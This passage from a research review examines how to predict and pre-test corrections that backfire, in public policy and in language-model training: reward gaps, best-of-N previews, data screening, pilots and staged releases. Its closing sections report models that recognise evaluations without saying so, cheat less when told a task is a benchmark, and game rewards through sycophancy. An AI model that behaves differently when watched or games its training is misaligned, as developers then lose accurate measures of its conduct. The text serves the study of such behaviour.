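Most of Stibe and Cugelman's twelve categories of backfire describe causes. "Reverse norming" means telling people that a bad behavior is common, which may make it seem normal. "Mistailoring" includes showing the average to people who already do better than average. A designer can check for both before a campaign begins. "Misanticipating" is less useful because it covers rules that people used in ways nobody expected, which a designer can't check for in advance.

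The categories also overlap. Stibe and Cugelman put an anti-smoking campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris under reverse norming, but they explain its failure by teenagers' dislike of being told what to do, which belongs under "defiance arousing". Osman and colleagues similarly give a message about spending that affected spendthrifts and misers differently as an example of opposition from the surroundings, although that difference was in the people. Designers can use such lists as reminders of what to look for, but not to predict which interventions will backfire. A predictor has to be observable beforehand, and it is more convincing if someone stated it before seeing the results.

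### Predictors with fairly good evidence

The predictor with the best evidence is a mismatch in what training rewards. A correction should backfire if the behavior it targets tends to earn a higher reward than the alternatives. Shapira and colleagues derived this condition before testing it, and their results agreed with it. Wen and colleagues' results also fit, because rewarding actual correctness largely prevented the problem.

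The formula follows directly from how idealized training works, so it is less of a discovery about models than it may seem. It is uncertain whether rewards measured beforehand predict the effects of real training. For instance, Claude 2's reward model increased or reduced the repetition of users' mistakes, depending on the method and the starting model. Developers should therefore measure rewards on the kinds of answers that the planned training will produce.

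The condition requires only a process that makes high-scoring behavior more common, so it could apply to people who repeat whatever earns them money or approval. But researchers have no ready record of the rewards a teenager receives. Gottfredson and her colleagues came fairly close to making one when they recorded how young people responded to talk of breaking rules in nearly 400 after-school activities. They showed when encouragement was common, but did not measure how much crime it caused.

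Another warning sign is that a correction acts on something visible instead of the behavior itself. Malik used a model of fines in 1990 to predict that offenders would spend more on hiding their offenses. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning and the misspelled hashtags on Instagram fit this pattern, although neither was a planned test of it. In a milder example from Osman and colleagues, information led people to choose healthier food in a simulated supermarket but had no long-term effect on their weight.

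Corrections don't always backfire. OpenAI saw no clear harm after it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. Jiang and colleagues' strong penalties reduced cheating on new problems, although their monitor could only estimate whether a program cheated. The danger probably depends on how closely the visible sign tracks the behavior and how strongly the correction acts on that sign. These factors mainly predict displacement of the behavior and give little reason to expect the total to rise.

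Training in a narrow setting also predicts displacement. MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat-based safety training is the clearest case, and Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea more directly with cues that resembled the harmful training data. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in several settings with a small set of examples, all of them advice to users. Narrow data can therefore work if the model applies what it learned to other settings. People may also learn to behave well only where they were taught, but the human trials above did not test this.

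### Predictors with mixed or weak evidence

People seem likely to evade a restriction when they have an easy alternative. Some users turned to VPNs after China blocked Instagram, and some moved to new websites after Reddit's bans. Osman and colleagues describe a ban on bottled water after which people drank more sugary drinks and threw away as many bottles as before, though that study only compared behaviour before and after the ban. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), an analysis of 123 randomised trials, found that nudges tended to look less effective when researchers measured outcomes more broadly. Broader measures account for substitution. For instance, a clinic's reminder may bring in patients who would otherwise have had the same vaccine at a pharmacy.

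When people switch to an alternative, this usually shrinks an intervention's benefit rather than reversing it, and sometimes little switching occurs. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures that target places with a lot of crime, such as extra police patrols. The measures generally reduced crime without pushing much of it into nearby areas, even though offenders could have walked a few streets further. Some offenders may have gone further away or turned to other crimes, but the result shows that an available alternative is not enough to predict displacement. How hard it is to switch and how attached people are to the original activity probably matter too.

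The evidence for peer contagion is weaker than its popularity suggests. McCord proposed it only after seeing the harmful results in her own study, and a later review by Weiss and colleagues found little support for it. Welsh and Rocque found that all four programmes for juveniles with harmful results worked in groups, but this could be chance. If 80% of all such programmes use groups, there is a 41% chance that four picked at random all will. Five of the harmful programmes for adults worked with one person at a time. Unstructured time among troubled teenagers is a more plausible warning sign than group treatment in general, but no trial has randomly assigned young people to more or less of it and measured their later crime.

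Distrust of the source has little support as a predictor. The experiment on skeptical readers had mixed results, and Martel and Rand's warning labels helped even people who distrusted fact-checkers. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa compared meta-analyses across many fields. Among interventions aimed at social conditions, programs to make institutions more trustworthy had the second-smallest effects on behavior, after legal and administrative sanctions. This suggests that building trust would not change behavior much, though distrust could still be a cause of backfires.

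Reactance similarly lacks support. It could explain why some teenagers smoke more after a lecture, but distraction better explains the crashes near the Texas signs. Both distrust and reactance depend on what a person thinks of whoever is giving the message. A language model can imitate someone who resents an order, but the AI training failures described above can arise without resentment, simply because training makes high-scoring answers more common.

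The idea that combining several changes is dangerous comes mostly from OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which the company offered afterward and did not test. Some other combinations did no obvious harm. In the Texas prison trial, boys who had a prison stay and counselling did no worse than boys who had only counselling. Most of the nudges DellaVigna and Linos studied also combined several techniques, such as simpler wording and a reminder, and few backfired. Combining changes does make a failure harder to explain.

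The table ranks the predictors by the strength of their evidence:

| Predictor | Applies to | Evidence | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target behavior earns a higher reward | Models, and people in principle | Strong for models, weak for people | How much more weight training gives to answers that show the behavior |
| The correction acts on a visible sign | Both | Fairly strong, but for displacement | The gap between what the correction detects and an independent count |
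| Training covers a narrow setting | Models, with no test in people | Fairly strong, but for displacement | The gap between results in familiar and unfamiliar settings |
| Alternatives are easy to reach | Both | Mixed, and mostly for displacement | The total across the original activity and its likely substitutes |
| The intervention gathers high-risk people | People | Weak | How often participants encourage each other's misconduct |
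| Recipients distrust the source or resent control | People | Weak | Trust and resentment before the message, and behavior after it |
| Several changes are combined | Both | Very weak | The combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects |

The reward mismatch is the only predictor of true backfire with strong evidence, and that evidence comes from models. For people, the record of a particular kind of programme is probably a better guide than any general mechanism. A city deciding whether to send teenagers on prison visits doesn't need to know whether contagion or reactance caused the harm in earlier trials, because the results already point towards harm. A new kind of programme has no such record, so the best available starting estimate is the nudge units' backfire rate of about one in twenty or thirty.

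## Testing a correction before wide use

If one correction in 25 backfires, someone who predicts that no correction will backfire is right 96% of the time but never catches a backfire. A pre-test's overall accuracy matters less than how many backfires it catches and how many harmless corrections it flags. Suppose a pre-test flags 60% of the corrections that would backfire and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 corrections, it flags 24 of the 40 that would backfire and 96 of the other 960. Of the flagged corrections, 20% would backfire, compared with 4% of all corrections, which is a good reason to run a careful trial of a flagged correction but not to abandon it. For most pre-tests, nobody seems to have measured how often they catch backfires or how often they flag harmless corrections.

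### Writing out the harm in advance

Planners of public health programmes often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a programme should work. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) proposed drawing a second one of how it could do harm. Planners can draw ideas for it from theories of how people's choices interact with their social surroundings, comparisons with similar programmes, and local people who can see how the plan might go wrong.

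Bonell and colleagues use the example of an English youth programme of the 2000s that aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy. In an evaluation by Meg Wiggins and colleagues (2009), 16% of the young women in the programme reported a pregnancy, compared with 6% in a matched comparison group. The young women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so part of the gap may have had other causes. A dark logic model could have included peer contagion, which McCord, Dishion and Poulin had warned about in 1999. But Bonell and colleagues applied their method to this programme after the result was known, when it is much easier to think of a plausible route to harm.

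*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial of volunteer "alcohol health champions", set out its dark logic model before the results were in. The researchers used a published list of five kinds of harm to identify possible harms, and planned to look for evidence for or against each one. Testing how well such models predict harm would mean collecting many of them and counting how many of the listed harms occurred and how many actual harms were not listed. Nobody seems to have done this, and Bonell and colleagues present dark logic as a guide to evaluation, not a replacement for it.

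Dark logic is probably most useful for deciding what to measure. A controlled trial that measures the target behavior can reveal a backfire even if nobody thought of a mechanism. For example, *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* reports that a trial of the British school programme Achievement for All found that the programme had harmed reading progress. Overshoot and displacement are easier to miss, because a trial can detect them only if it also measures the opposite error or the places where the behavior might move.

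### Pilots large enough to find harm

A pilot with a randomly assigned control group is the most direct test for a backfire. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Small pilots miss all but severe harm:

| Rise in the target behavior | People needed per group | Chance that a pilot with 200 per group detects it |
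|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 9% |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 33% |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 80% |

Rare behaviors need larger pilots still. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 people per group.

Testing for more possible harms requires larger groups. If researchers name five harm outcomes and divide the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them, the requirement in the first row rises from 3,800 to about 5,700 per group. Researchers can accept more false alarms if they are using the pilot only to decide whether to investigate further. A one-sided test for harm at the 10% level needs about 2,200 per group.

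Developers can easily collect thousands of answers from a language model, but the sample size that matters may be the number of training runs, because two runs of the same training can produce different models. Ten thousand answers from one corrected model can show that this model got worse. Showing that the correction usually makes models worse would take several training runs with the correction and several without it.

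A stopping rule specifies in advance how bad the results must be to end the pilot early. Researchers who check the data five times, and stop whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level, have about a 14% chance of stopping a useless but harmless programme or declaring it a success. The statistician Stuart Pocock showed how to avoid this with a stricter threshold at every check, about 1.6% for five checks. With that threshold, early stopping protects people mainly against severe harm. In a pilot with 3,800 people per group, the first of five checks would detect a rise from 10% to 20% almost every time, but a rise to 12% only about one time in eight.

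The rule also has to bind whoever runs the programme, or the authorities may end the evaluation and keep the programme, as they did with California's prison visits. Ending an intervention may not undo its effects, as with the fines for late parents in Haifa.

### Forecasts by experts and language models

Asking experts is much cheaper than running a trial, but they may be poor at choosing between plausible ideas. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain, and asked outside judges to predict the results. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, but the judges failed to predict which would work best. The study didn't directly test whether experts can recognize a harmful programme.

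Language models have done better. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated treatment effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 in the 2024 preprint, by Hewitt and colleagues. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts and remained accurate for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, but they systematically overestimated effect sizes. The correlation was lower for 15 large multi-treatment studies, although still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

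Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave newer models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. On 862 questions from 21 papers released after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect of the other papers. Almost 40% of the model's squared error came from sampling noise in the studies, which no forecaster could have predicted.

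These forecasts are still too imprecise to rule out moderate harm. A rise in a behavior from 10% to 12% is about 0.067 standard deviations, not much larger than GPT-6 Astra's median error and smaller than its average error of 0.098. The sample also contained relatively few harmful results, and the models predicted few, so their average error could be small even if they predicted backfires poorly. Vivalt does not report accuracy separately for effects in the wrong direction.

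The models' uncertainty estimates may be more useful. For five of the six models tested, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83%. A planner could run a larger pilot whenever the lower end of the range includes serious harm. But ranges that contain 80% of results overall can still be inaccurate at the harmful end.

Two other results bear on the kinds of backfire that researchers report most often. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 published field experiments, but did less well on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Many corrections of human behavior involve social norms. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions,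 where a treatment affects some people differently from others, as when a correction backfires only among committed partisans or hesitant parents.

### Previewing what training will reward

Developers of language models can measure the reward gap for the target behavior before any training takes place.

Best-of-N selection is a cheap way to preview the result. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for it:

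change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As before, g is 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends increasingly on whether those few answers show the behavior.

A preview with a small N can therefore predict the wrong direction of change. Take the earlier example in which 60% of answers correct the user and score 1, 36% agree and score 0, and 4% agree and score 5. The base model agrees 40% of the time. Picking the best of two answers lowers agreement to 21%, and the best of four lowers it to 17%. Agreement then rises to 48% with 16 answers and 93% with 64. A developer who stopped at four would expect the training to reduce sycophancy. Trying several values of N takes little compute and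 shows whether the trend reverses within that range. But full training can change a model more than selecting from 64 answers does, so a reversal could still come later.

The method has a mixed record. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward gap predicted the direction in which best-of-N selection changed behavior. But with Claude 2's reward model, best-of-N selection reduced the repetition of users' mistakes while reinforcement learning increased it, so a preview would have been wrong. This may be because the starting models were different, so developers should preview with the model they plan to train.

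### Screening the training data

If a model will learn by imitating fixed examples, developers can also check the examples. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. They had a model answer questions with instructions to show the trait and again with instructions to avoid it, then took the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. This difference gives a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists screening data as one use of such directions, along with monitoring and steering a model.

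To screen a dataset, the developer compares each answer in it with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

predicted push = average of (a_data − a_model) · v

Here a_data and a_model are the model's internal activity for the two answers. A positive result means the data should push the model towards the trait. In tests on two small models, datasets with a larger predicted push generally produced more of the trait. The method also identified some harmful examples that another language model had not flagged.

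The best-known accuracy figures are correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between how far a model moved along the direction during training and its later behavior, but that movement can be measured only after training. Movement along the direction for a different trait also correlated with the behavior, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a high score may partly reflect data that is bad in some general way. The method is less useful for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and there is no finished dataset to screen. It detects only traits that someone thought to look for, and there is no published record of it catching a correction that would have backfired.

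### Held-out tests and ablations

A held-out test measures the target behavior in conditions the correction was not trained or tuned on. In AI training, these tests have the best record of any method, although they usually detect displacement. Such tests showed that MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training had worked only in chat, that Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful data, and that training Claude on test-like dilemmas did not improve its conduct in a separate audit.

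Asking more test questions of the same kind can't replace testing in different conditions. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent attempts, its true rate of misbehavior in those conditions is probably below 0.1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts. Asking ten times as many standard questions would not have revealed how the model trained on poisonous fish recipes behaved when someone mentioned a fishing trip.

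Testing in other languages is sensible for the same reason, but the evidence that a correction's effect can reverse between languages comes mainly from Fukui's simulations, which rely on an uncertain index. The main reason to do it is that translating a test takes little work.

An ablation, which means retraining an update with one change left out each time, would have helped explain the GPT-4o update. But the results can be misleading if the changes interact. In the earlier example, three equal changes together put flattering answers 0.2 points ahead, and leaving out any one puts candid answers 0.2 points ahead again. A developer who tried only one removal would blame that change, although the other two are just as responsible. Leaving out each change in turn takes three extra training runs. Testing every combination takes eight runs, or 1,024 with ten changes.

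### Staged release

A staged release limits how many people a bad correction can reach. In public health, the stages can also provide a control group. The alcohol trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which areas start the programme at different, randomly chosen times and those still waiting serve as the control group.

Releasing the GPT-4o update to 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users would have limited exposure to about 5 million people and still supplied far more than the 3,800 conversations per group needed to detect a moderate rise in sycophancy. But user ratings can favor the behavior a test is meant to detect, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test, and a larger or slower release doesn't correct that. A staged release helps only if someone scores a random sample of conversations for the target behavior.

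OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, adversarial audits, simulations of public release, and monitoring of models that its own staff use. The last two could reveal problems before the public encounters them, although staff may use a model very differently from most customers.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness weakens any test that a model can distinguish from ordinary use. Monitoring models in real use may not fully make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Developers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

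A model may recognize a test without acting differently, so rates of test recognition don't show how far the results are off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The report gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

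*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and increasing that awareness reduced it. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was right and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

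In a small experiment on Anthropic's models, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. The line may have worked because it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

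Evaluation awareness is especially misleading in a before-and-after comparison, because a correction can change how often a model suspects a test. Suppose a correction raises misconduct in real use from 10% to 12%, and the model misbehaves only a quarter as often when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20% of tests before the correction and 60% afterwards, measured misconduct falls from 8.5% to 6.6%, so the correction appears to have worked. To catch this, a developer could run each test with and without a line that reveals the test's purpose, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

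### A procedure in order

1. Write down the target behavior, the opposite error and the places where the behavior could move, then choose a measure for each. This is only reasonable, since dark logic models have no record of successful prediction.
2. Look for earlier controlled trials of the same kind of correction. There is good evidence for this step where such trials exist, as with prison visits.
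3. For a model, measure the reward gap and try best-of-N selection at several values of N. The evidence is mixed.
4. Screen any fixed training data for the traits it could induce. There is some evidence from small models, but none that it catches backfires.
5. Run a randomised pilot large enough to detect the smallest harm that would matter, and agree on a stopping rule first. This step has the strongest support. For a model, repeat the training several times if the budget allows.
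6. Test a model in settings unlike its training, with and without signs that it is a test. The evidence is good for unfamiliar settings, weaker for languages, and still preliminary for signs of a test.
7. Release the correction in random stages and score real behavior instead of satisfaction. Random assignment has strong support, but there is little direct evidence on how many backfires a staged release catches.
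8. If the target behavior rises, stop, and then remove the changes one at a time to find the cause. This is only reasonable, and it may not undo harm that has already happened.
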